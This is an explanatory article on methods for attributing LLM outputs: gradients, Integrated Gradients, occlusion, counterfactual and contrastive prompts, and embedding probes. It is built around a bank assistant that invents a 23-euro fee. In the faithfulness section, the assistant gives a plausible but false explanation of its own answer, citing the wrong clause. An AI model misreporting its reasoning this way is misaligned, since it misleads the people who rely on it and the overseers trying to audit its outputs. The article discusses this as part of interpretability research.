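# Explaining the outputs of large language models with gradient attributions, occlusion, counterfactual prompts and embedding analysis

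## How a language model produces an answer, and the four ways of explaining it

Explaining a large language model's output means identifying which parts of the input text, or which features of the model's internal state, led to it. Suppose a bank's assistant summarises a loan contract for a customer, and the summary includes an early repayment fee of 23 euros. The contract contains no such fee, and someone at the bank must explain where the number came from.

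A language model produces an answer by predicting text one small piece at a time. Each of the four methods for explaining its answers measures or alters some stage of that prediction, so this section describes the stages first.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. First, a program called a tokeniser cuts the contract and the bank's instructions into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while rare words and numbers are often split into several. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) notes that some tokenisers split the number 23 into "2" and "3".

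The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often thousands of them) that it learned in training. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list at every position using the lists at earlier positions. The word "fee" starts with the same list in every contract. Dozens of layers later, the list at that position also reflects the words before it, so "fee" has a different list in "late payment fee" than in "new card fee". "Embedding" can refer to the starting lists, the later ones, or a single list that represents a whole sentence or document.

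The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A sampling procedure then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The model adds this token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next position until it produces a token that marks the end.

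Write *x* for the prompt, meaning everything the model received, and *y* for the response, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ. The probability of the whole response is then a product of next-token probabilities, the form that Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, takes as a starting point:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

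A model might produce the answer "23 euros" as three tokens. In this example, with invented numbers, it assigns "2" a probability of 0.5 given the prompt, "3" a probability of 0.8 given the prompt and "2", and "euros" a probability of 0.9 given the prompt and "23". The probability of the response is the product, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three factors are −0.693, −0.223 and −0.105, and their sum, −1.02, is the log-probability of the response. Researchers use logarithms because the product of many probabilities becomes too small to work with easily. If every token in a 200-token summary has a probability of 0.9, the summary has a probability of about 7 in ten billion and a log-probability of about −21.

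The 0.5 is the probability that the answer *begins* with a 2, which includes 20, 23 and 250 euros as well as 2 euros. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* separates 2 from the longer numbers by counting "2" as the answer only when the next token marks the end.

There is a further complication in the step that produced the "3". By then the "2" was already part of the text that the model was reading. As Nguyen stresses, each generated token is an output at one step and an input at all the later ones. Ask what led to the "3" and "the 2 before it" is a correct answer, though of no use to the bank. Current models stretch the problem out, because many of them generate a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and every token of that reasoning feeds into the fee. The bank may never see it. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, developers who reach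 the company's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface do not get the reasoning back at all, and Anthropic's own interface offers a summary of it. (Diffusion language models, a less common design, refine a whole sequence over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and the formula above does not describe how they generate.)

The output also depends on chance, so the same prompt can produce different outputs from one run to the next. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) count this variation among the main obstacles to explaining these systems. With the numbers above and tokens drawn at random, about 36 runs in 100 would give exactly this answer. Nothing in the contract explains why this customer got one of those 36, but an analyst can hope to explain why the probability was 0.36 when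 it should have been close to zero.

### Four questions

NIST, the US standards body, names four techniques for explaining a language model's outputs, along with surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate a complex one.

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive a score is to each input token. The analyst chooses a score, such as the log-probability of the "2", and computes its gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each number in the input embeddings changes slightly. One backward pass through the layers gives these rates for all the input tokens at once, and the analyst then combines each token's rates into a single number. The resulting set of scores, one for each part of the input, is called an attribution. The method is fast and covers every token, but it measures the effect of tiny changes to the embeddings, and most of those changes don't correspond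 to any text that someone could write.

Occlusion measures how the probability of an answer changes when part of the input is removed. The analyst deletes or masks a sentence, keeps the answer "23 euros" fixed, and computes its probability again. Suppose the contract has a clause that charges 23 euros for late payment. Without that clause, the three token probabilities fall to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their product to 0.045. The log-probability drops from −1.02 to −3.10, so the answer is eight times less likely. If deleting any other clause barely changes the log-probability, the answer probably depends mainly on the late-payment clause.

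A counterfactual prompt changes one part of the original prompt and leaves the rest alone. The bank edits the late-payment charge from 23 to 40 euros and runs the assistant again. If the summary now gives an early repayment fee of 40 euros, the number almost certainly came from that clause, which is a more specific finding than occlusion gave. Because outputs vary between runs, Goethals and colleagues ask how the edit changes the probability that an output has the feature of interest.

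Unlike the other three methods, embedding analysis examines how the model represents something. An analyst might measure how close the embeddings of "late payment charge" and "early repayment fee" are to each other, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the embeddings which kind of charge a passage describes. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes attribution methods, which score what each input contributed to a prediction, from probes, which identify what properties the embeddings carry. A model can carry information that plays no part in a given answer. If the two kinds of charge were nearly indistinguishable inside the model, that would suggest how the mix-up happened, but the analyst would still need evidence that this caused it.

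*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also covers two approaches beyond these four. Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens, and attention weights record how strongly a layer draws on each position.

These methods can explain a single output, such as this fee in this summary, or the assistant's general behaviour, such as whether it tends to turn late-payment charges into repayment fees. Reports often blur the two. An occlusion result on one contract doesn't show the bank how many other customers received an invented fee; to find out, it has to run several hundred contracts and count. Even if that count finds the mix-up in 4% of summaries, this customer's 23 euros may have come from somewhere else, such as an example in the bank's instructions. Gradients and occlusion start from one output, so an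 analyst can only generalise by repeating them. A probe needs many examples before it works. Counterfactual prompts serve either purpose, depending on how many prompts the analyst edits.

### What access each technique needs

What the analyst can get from the model often limits which of the four methods they can use.

| Technique | Access needed | If the model returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | Weights, to compute gradients | Impossible |
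| Occlusion | Log-probabilities for a fixed response | Approximate: run each version many times and count answers |
| Counterfactual prompts | Text output | Works, with repeated runs |
| Embedding analysis | The model's own embeddings | Impossible for that model |

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machines can in principle fill every row. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that log-probabilities are easy to read off a model that runs locally. However, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) lists servers that run compressed ("quantised") models among the places where gradients are unavailable.

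Most banks, though, rent a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive responses, and over the past year and a half these interfaces have increasingly restricted access to log-probabilities. Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on one of its platforms in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to examine the model's choices. Gemini 3.0 Pro arrived that November without them. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. OpenAI's models used to be the exception, but the same paper found that the number of alternative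 tokens they report at each position had fallen from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* now tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do, though GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning. Some Chinese providers are less restrictive. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists up to 20 alternatives per position for DeepSeek and up to 5 for Alibaba's Qwen, but warns that endpoints for reasoning models may restrict the option.

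Many APIs return log-probabilities only for the tokens they have just generated. Occlusion needs the probability of "23 euros" after the clause has been removed, when the model may well generate a different answer, so these APIs may not return it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) score fixed responses directly on models with open weights, but for two of OpenAI's models they had to use a proxy in which the model chose between set options.

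The remaining option is to sample, which means running the model repeatedly and counting how often the fee appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated runs as a less efficient way to approximate probabilities that an API withholds. The loss of efficiency is large. If 36 of 100 runs state the fee, the true rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower, and the bank needs a new batch of runs for every clause it removes. One advantage of sampling is that it can count every summary that states a 23-euro fee, whatever the wording, whereas a log-probability applies to one exact string of tokens.

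Gradients computed by running the same contract through an open-weight model explain only that model. If it makes the same mistake as the bank's assistant, that is weak evidence about the assistant.

The bank has some things that an outsider lacks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a financial firm's rented assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the assistant draws on, so it can replay what happened with the parts it controls. Only the company that built the model can look inside it. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs reaches conclusions with much lower confidence. The paper calls the firm's position "grey-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,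 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for limited access to model internals such as log-probabilities and embeddings, which the firm may not have, so it is safer to state exactly what someone can access than to call it "grey-box".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

With a text-only model, the easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the assistant why it stated the fee. Suppose it replies that clause 9 of the contract, "Early repayment", sets the fee at 23 euros. The bank's complaints manager finds a clause 9 with that title and is satisfied. But clause 9 lets the customer repay early at no cost. The probability of "23 euros" stays at 0.36 when an analyst deletes clause 9, but drops to 0.045 when the analyst deletes the late-payment clause instead.

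The assistant's account was plausible, in that it convinced the person who read it, but it was not faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the output depended on. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. An attribution that puts most of its weight on two digits in an unrelated clause looks like a malfunction to most readers, but here it would be close to the truth. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, if it accurately reflects how the model went wrong, which is what the bank wants to know.

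"Faithful" also has a second meaning. In research on invented content, a summary is faithful when it sticks to its source. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. The bank's summary is unfaithful to the contract, but an explanation of how the model produced it can still be faithful to the model.

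The assistant's reply went wrong because it was generated like any other response, token by token, from a prompt that now included the mistaken fee. Nothing in that procedure ties the stated reason to whatever raised the probability of "23" the first time. Such explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help other models predict what the explaining models will do next. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model in the study, and those from the best performers corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Since the other two thirds remained wrong, the assistant's mention of clause 9 is best treated as a hypothesis, which the bank can test by deleting the clause and running the summary again.

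## Deciding exactly what is to be explained

Before the bank deletes any clauses, it has to decide what the test should explain. No method can run on the question "Which part of the contract led to the 23 euros?" alone, because a method needs one number to explain and a list of the things that can get credit for it. The bank can choose both in several ways, and different choices lead to different answers about the same summary.

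Deciding what to explain matters much less for classifiers, for which researchers developed many attribution methods. A classifier that takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "reject" has one output, and everything else is input. A language model also takes its own output as input. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". Both "black" and the French words already written, "Le chien est", help explain "noir", because a sentence that begins with those French words often continues with an adjective. An attribution could give most of the credit to either and be right, depending on the question.

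### Five choices and three common settings

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a statement of five choices, called an Attribution Contract. Nguyen also calls it an "explanatory setting", which is less confusing when the text being explained is itself a contract. The initials of the five choices spell SCOPE. The score is the number that the method explains, such as a token's logit or log-probability. Conditioning covers what the analyst holds fixed during the calculation, such as the words the model has already written. The output is the piece of text being explained, from one token to the whole answer. The process is the way the model generates text, such as left to right or by diffusion. The eligible parts are those that can receive credit.

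Three settings are common for ordinary left-to-right models. In the local next-token setting, the analyst explains a single token, and any earlier token can receive credit, including those the model generated. For "noir", this includes both "black" in the prompt and the generated words "Le chien est". In the prompt-conditioned setting, the analyst explains the same token but holds the generated words fixed and gives credit only to the prompt, so "black" should receive the most. In the whole-span setting, the analyst explains a longer stretch of output, such as the full translation, usually through its combined log-probability.

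The invented numbers from the bank's case show how much these can differ. Removing the late-payment clause lowers the log-probability of "23 euros" by 2.08, of which 1.61 comes from the "2" and only 0.47 from the "3". An analyst who explains the "3" alone in the prompt-conditioned setting would see less than a quarter of the clause's effect. In the local setting, the clause would also share the attribution with the "2".

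Software can make it easy to overlook which setting is in use, and heat maps from different settings can look alike. In *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for the open-source attribution library Captum, a single call returns one set of scores for the whole generated text and another for each token in it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response and gives no credit to punctuation or formatting markers.

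### Credit on the model's own words

Suppose the bank's analyst explains the "3" in the local setting, and most of the credit goes to the summary's own words, "fee of 2". This doesn't show that the contract hardly mattered or that the model made the number up. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit on the model's earlier words as an answer to a question about the prompt.

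The mistake would lead the bank to fix the wrong problem. If the model made up numbers regardless of the contract, the obvious remedies would be a different model, less random sampling, or an instruction not to invent figures. None of these addresses the late-payment clause, which is where the 23 came from. The bank would probably do better to separate the two kinds of charge more clearly in the text it gives the assistant.

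Nguyen measured how credit is divided across the input, using 120 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The model answered each question in at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, to the logit of each generated token in the local setting. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit, the question 25% and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) 10%. The other 36% went to template tokens, which separate the parts of a conversation. Much of that share went to the marker that opens the text, which tends to receive a lot of credit even though it carries no content.

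Many analysts leave such markers out. Without them, the figures would be about 45% for the model's own words, 39% for the question and 16% for the system prompt.

An analyst who wants to know about the prompt has to make the generated words ineligible before running the method, because crossing them out of the results afterward can leave the prompt tokens in a different order. When Nguyen made those words ineligible and ran the method again, the rank correlation between the old and new orders of the prompt tokens was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Only about half of the five top-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

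The choice of score mattered about as much. With everything else the same, the rank correlation was 0.57 between attributions of the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. This may seem odd, since all three describe how strongly the model favours the same token. The gradients show why. Write *z*(*y*) for the logit of token *y*, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input embeddings. Then

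∇ log *p*(*y*) = ∇*z*(*y*) − Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ∇*z*(*v*)

∇*p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × ∇ log *p*(*y*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The first equation subtracts whatever raises all the likely tokens together. If the heading "Fees and charges" raises the logit of every digit equally, it earns credit for the logit of "2". It earns almost none for the log-probability if digits already hold nearly all the probability, because the competitors rose just as much. The second equation multiplies every part's score by the same number, so for a single input it can't change their order. Integrated Gradients, however, adds up gradients from a series of altered inputs, and *p*(*y*) is different at each of them.

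The log-probability is the better choice for the bank because the complaint is that the assistant wrote this instead of something else, and because log-probabilities can be summed over several tokens.

These percentages shouldn't be carried over to other systems. Nguyen measured them on short answers to 120 of the 3,610 questions in the validation set, a number limited by the computing budget. They also come from one method and one small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients accounted for the score more fully when this selection of sub-networks was held fixed. The framework also doesn't specify which setting to use, because that depends on what the analyst wants to know. I think it is safer to generalize the qualitative finding that two analysts can run the same method on the same answer and get noticeably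 different rankings without either making a mistake.

### Influence that passes through earlier text

Giving credit only to the prompt avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it can hide the source of an error in another way. Suppose the assistant writes "the contract sets a charge of 23 euros" in its reasoning before it answers. If the analyst holds that reasoning fixed and deletes the late-payment clause from the prompt, the probability of "23" in the summary may barely change, because the number is still in the reasoning. The clause then gets almost no credit, even though the number came from it.

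Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, demonstrate this with school maths problems. They inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem, let the model work through it, and asked which sentences in the problem the model's final sentence depended on. In one example, the usual approach, which adds up the prompt's direct effects, missed two sentences that the model needed for the answer. Their method, CAGE, first scores how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it, then multiplies these shares along every path back to the prompt. If the bank's summary depends 80% on the note about 23 euros, and the note depends 90% on the late-payment clause, the clause gets a 72% share through that path.

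They then measured the fraction of the relevant sentences that received close to an equal share of the credit. With a base method that removes sentences, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.23 to 0.43 on Qwen 3 8B. With Integrated Gradients on the same model, the fraction was 0.58 with or without CAGE. CAGE discards negative influence and forces the shares for each step to add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not as a description of the model's computation.

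The bank can also explain the reasoning and the answer as one span, so that the explanation includes the clause's effect on the reasoning. This works only if the bank can see the reasoning.

The problem grows when an assistant works over many turns and calls other software. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer, at turn 28, that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single attribution over the whole conversation gives the most credit to turn 27, where the booking system confirmed the cancellation. That turn contains nothing about insurance eligibility, which the assistant had worked out at turn 24 from an illness the customer mentioned at turn 23 and an insurance entry the booking system returned at turn 9. The paper's method repeats the attribution at each assistant turn it reaches, until it arrives at text from the user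 or the system prompt. On one set of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources it found from 18% to 87%. But language models also produced the reference answers, so the figures measure agreement with a careful annotation rather than with what happened inside the model that wrote the conversation.

### Why this word and not another

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives the example of a model that answers "by train" when asked how Ann will travel. The model answers "by train" rather than "on foot" because the letter it was asked about mentions meeting Ann at the train station.

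Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this idea to language models. They noticed that when a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary attributions tend to put the most credit on "from". This is true but dull, since "from" mainly explains why the next word ends in "-ing". So they explained the difference between two scores instead:

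*z*(target) − *z*(alternative)

The attribution shifts to "dog" when we ask why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking". The French translation should work the same way, with "black" explaining why the model wrote "noir" rather than "blanc", and the masculine noun "chien" explaining why it wrote "noir" rather than "noire". Comparing two candidate tokens also solves part of the earlier problem about scores, because the difference between their logits always equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

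The bank should think about where to put the contrast. Suppose the full sentence in the summary is "There is an early repayment fee of 23 euros". By the time the model reaches the number, it has already committed itself to a fee. The first wrong word is "an", where "no" would have been right. With invented probabilities for the word after "There is":

| Version of the contract | "an" | "no" | log-probability of "an" minus that of "no" |
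|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the late-payment clause | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.10 |
| Without the heading "Fees and charges" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Without a contrast, both the clause and the heading seem to matter, because removing either makes "an" less likely. The contrast shows that the heading makes the output more likely to mention fees, but has no effect on whether it states that there is a fee. The clause accounts for a difference of 1.79.

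Yin and Neubig tested whether contrasts help people by asking ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2, a 2019 model that is now outdated, would predict. Explanations raised the students' accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% without any to 63.1%–64.0% with ordinary attributions and 64.6%–65.6% with contrastive ones.

More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often the approach applies to real errors in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, agent tasks, mathematics and code. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on course. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the test, yielded a usable pair of tokens. For instruction-following and agent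 tasks, they couldn't find a suitable replacement in about two thirds of cases. Many errors build up over several steps, and no single token marks where the answer goes wrong.

Where a pair exists, comparing the two can be informative. When asked for a travel itinerary without commas, the smallest model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". Tan and colleagues compared the comma with "and", and found that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma as it should have, though it did in a larger model. The choice of alternative may not matter much. When they tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. Twelve cases is very few, so the bank should still try a second contrast before relying on the first.

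*Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Inseq, includes a ready-made function for contrastive attribution. In its example, a translation model gives the masculine Italian article "il" a much higher probability than the feminine "la" before "manager", and the attribution assigns most of the credit for this difference to the word "manager".

### How large the parts should be

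An analyst can assign attribution scores to tokens, words, sentences, whole documents or the turns of a conversation. Token scores are precise but hard to read, and a 40-page contract has tens of thousands of tokens. A single score for the whole contract would not show which passages affected the output.

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) cites a user study by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) in which sentences suited people best when they checked a model's statements by hand. But a sentence may hold several facts. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly decided not to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to someone who won't eat raw meat. Sentence scores pointed to the right two sentences but did not show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the *only* dish. When a user split off phrases such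 as "signature and only dish", those phrases received much of the attribution. The explanation's fidelity, which here reflects how sharply the answer changes when the top-scoring parts are removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Four experts compared explanations whose parts people had chosen by hand with explanations from two automatic methods, and preferred those with hand-chosen parts 64% of the time. This is weak evidence because there were so few judges. Choosing the parts by hand also makes it easy to keep adjusting them until the explanation looks sensible, so the analyst should decide on them in advance.

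One of the automatic methods, MExGen by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), starts with large parts and divides only those with the highest scores. This saves a lot of computation on long documents, but as Boyle and colleagues point out, it can miss an important phrase inside a part that scored low overall. Clauses are a natural starting point for the bank, as long as it also divides one or two lower-scoring clauses to check for missed phrases.

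If a method scores tokens and the analyst wants to rank sentences, the rule for combining token scores can change the ranking too. Suppose one sentence has 30 tokens that score 0.01 each and another has 5 tokens that score 0.04 each. Adding the scores puts the long sentence first, by 0.30 to 0.20, while averaging them puts the short one first. A third option is to take the maximum, as Tang and colleagues do when they score a whole conversation turn by its highest-scoring sentence.

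### A checklist to fill in first

The bank has to explain both why the summary mentions a fee at all and why the amount is 23 euros. Each question needs its own copy of this list. The right-hand column covers the mention of a fee and applies when the assistant answers without reasoning first.

| Choice | What to write down | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact words, and the first token where they go wrong | "There is an early repayment fee of 23 euros"; "an" |
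| Contrast | What the model should have written there, or "none" | "no" |
| Score | The quantity, and the tokens it covers | Log-probability of "an" minus log-probability of "no" |
| Held fixed | Text and settings that stay the same throughout | The summary up to and including "There is" |
| Process | Model and version, order of generation, sampling, any reasoning | The assistant's current version; left to right; random sampling; no reasoning |
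| Eligible parts | What can get credit, and what can't | Every clause and each of the bank's instructions; not the summary's own words or template markers |
| Unit | The size of the parts, and how to combine smaller scores | Whole clauses, then phrases within the top clauses and two others; no combining, since each part is removed whole |

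## Gradient attributions

Suppose a bank's assistant runs on an open-weight model on the bank's own machines, so that the analyst has the weights needed to compute gradients. When the assistant applies the bank's checklist to a contract, a gradient attribution gives a score to each token in the contract and the instructions.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) traces gradient attribution to image classifiers, where researchers computed how sensitive the score for a class was to each pixel. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so for text, researchers compute the gradient with respect to the numbers in each token's input embedding, which can change by any amount.

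### From one score to a map of the prompt

1. Take the score from the checklist: the log-probability of "an" minus that of "no".
2. Run the model on the prompt and the fixed opening of the summary, and store what each layer computes.
3. Work backwards from the score, layer by layer, to the starting embeddings. The chain rule of calculus gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in each embedding. A token with 4,096 numbers in its embedding gets 4,096 rates.
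4. Reduce each token's rates to a single number.
5. Repeat for any other output token that needs an explanation.
6. Add up the results across output tokens, then combine the token scores into scores for clauses.

Standard software does step 3 automatically. Step 4 takes more thought. Write *xᵢ* for the embedding of token *i* and *gᵢ* for its list of rates. The two common reductions are the norm, which people usually mean by a "plain gradient" score, and the dot product with the embedding, called gradient times input:

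plain gradient: ‖*gᵢ*‖ = √(*gᵢ*₁² + *gᵢ*₂² + …)

gradient times input: *gᵢ* · *xᵢ* = *gᵢ*₁*xᵢ*₁ + *gᵢ*₂*xᵢ*₂ + …

Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient's norm is the largest effect, per unit of change, that a small change to the token's embedding can have on the score. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and unlike the norm, it can be negative.

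The difference is easy to see with invented embeddings of only two numbers each:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late" in the late-payment clause | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| "no" in clause 9 ("at no cost") | (2, −1) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| "and" in the heading | (2, −1.5) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 |

A heat map of the norms would colour all three tokens the same. The dot products suggest that "late" pushes the model towards stating a fee and that "no" pushes it away. An analyst who saw only the norms might blame clause 9 for the mistake, even though it was the only passage that pushed the model away from making it.

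Liu and colleagues show a real example of this ambiguity. They gave a small Llama model an instruction about how to behave and asked which words affected the logit of "truthful". The top word was "deceive". That makes sense if the instruction is not to deceive, but you can't tell from a norm whether "deceive" raised or lowered the logit.

You can't tell from a method's name which reduction it uses. In the same paper, the version of gradient times input multiplies the gradient and the input entry by entry and then takes a norm, so its scores have no sign either. The bank should record the formula as well as the name.

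The choice of reduction also affects step 6. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so with dot products the analyst can explain the log-probability of a whole sentence in one backward pass and get the same result as adding up the scores for its tokens. Norms don't add up this way. If a clause raises the log-probability of the first output token and lowers that of the second by the same amount, its two norms add up to a large score, but its norm for the whole sentence is zero.

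### Integrated Gradients and the completeness check

A gradient describes how the score behaves at one exact input, and this can be misleading when the score has levelled off. Take a function with a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

If a score rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1, both the gradient and gradient times input are 0 at *x* = 2. Yet the input matters, since changing *x* from 2 to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

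Similarly, as the probability of the next token approaches 1, the gradient of its log-probability shrinks towards zero, no matter which part of the prompt made the model so certain. This is one reason why Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, explain logits instead of probabilities. They acknowledge that a token's logit doesn't reflect influences that work by lowering the logits of competing tokens. The bank's contrastive score, the difference between the logits of "an" and "no", doesn't flatten just because the model is certain, and it also reflects anything that lowers the logit of "no".

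A score can also level off inside the network, where the choice of score doesn't help. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in 2017, and it deals with this by looking at more than one input. The analyst picks a reference input *x*′, often a prompt whose embeddings are all zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ *f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

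Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the real one, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient for token *i*. In the example, with a reference input of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

This is no coincidence. For sufficiently smooth functions, the attributions always add up to the difference in score between the two inputs, a property called completeness:

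Σᵢ IGᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

Analysts can use completeness to check the calculation, because software only approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points, or steps. Suppose it divides the path into equal parts and takes the gradient at the end of each. With one step, it uses only the gradient at *x* = 2, where the function is flat, so it returns 0 and misses the entire change. Five steps give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. The missing share, 20% and then 4%, is the residual. A coarse calculation can also overshoot, as taking the gradient at the *start* of each fifth would give 1.2.

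The analyst should increase the number of steps until the residual is small and the ranking of the clauses stops changing, then record both the residual and the number of steps.

A small residual doesn't mean that the reference input was a good choice. If the reference in the example is 1, the path lies entirely on the flat part and Integrated Gradients returns 0. If the reference is −1, it returns 2. All three answers satisfy completeness because each accounts for the change in score from its own reference.

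Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with two inputs in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* and describe the zero as a failure of Integrated Gradients. It might be fairer to say that the zero is correct but not what anyone wanted to know, since the method attributes the difference in score between the two ends of the path, and in their example the scores are the same.

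An all-zero prompt is a strange baseline for the bank's loan contract. The bank could instead use a row of padding tokens, or the same contract with a neutral sentence in place of the late-payment clause. The edited contract is closest to the complaint, but with it the bank can attribute the output only to the late-payment clause, since the rest of the text is identical.

The reference input is also a convenient way to hold text fixed. Nguyen set the reference for the model's own earlier words to their real embeddings, so those words stay the same along the whole path and their attribution is exactly zero.

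### Trouble on the path

Halfway between the all-zero prompt and the contract, every token's embedding is half its normal size. No word in the vocabulary has such an embedding, and the model was never trained on such a prompt. Integrated Gradients still gives the gradients there the same weight as those near the contract.

Liu and colleagues examined what happens along this path when Llama-3.2 1B predicts that a person described in a short text is a "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted the word "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients attributed much of the prediction to the first few tokens.

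When the embeddings were at about 1% of their full size, nearly all the sensitivity was at the start of the text, and it fell off roughly exponentially after that. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that draw a lot of attention in many models regardless of their meaning. The gradients were also very large there, so this part of the path dominated the average. Further along the path, words such as "and" often scored highest. They concluded that Integrated Gradients made the attribution worse and took about 20 times as much computation.

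However, other tests point the other way. Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing tokens with zeros. In one test they removed the top-scoring tokens, and in the other they removed everything else. Their overall score is high when the answer becomes unlikely in the first test and stays likely in the second:

| Ranking method | Factual sentences | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
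|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |

Here the plain gradient is hardly better than chance, and sometimes worse, while Integrated Gradients does well on questions about a paragraph, the closest of the three tasks to the bank's. Liu and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients beat every alternative for one combination of model and task, Gemma-3 4B on translation. The two papers used different models and tasks and removed different amounts of text, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. I wouldn't pick a method for the bank's assistant from either table alone.

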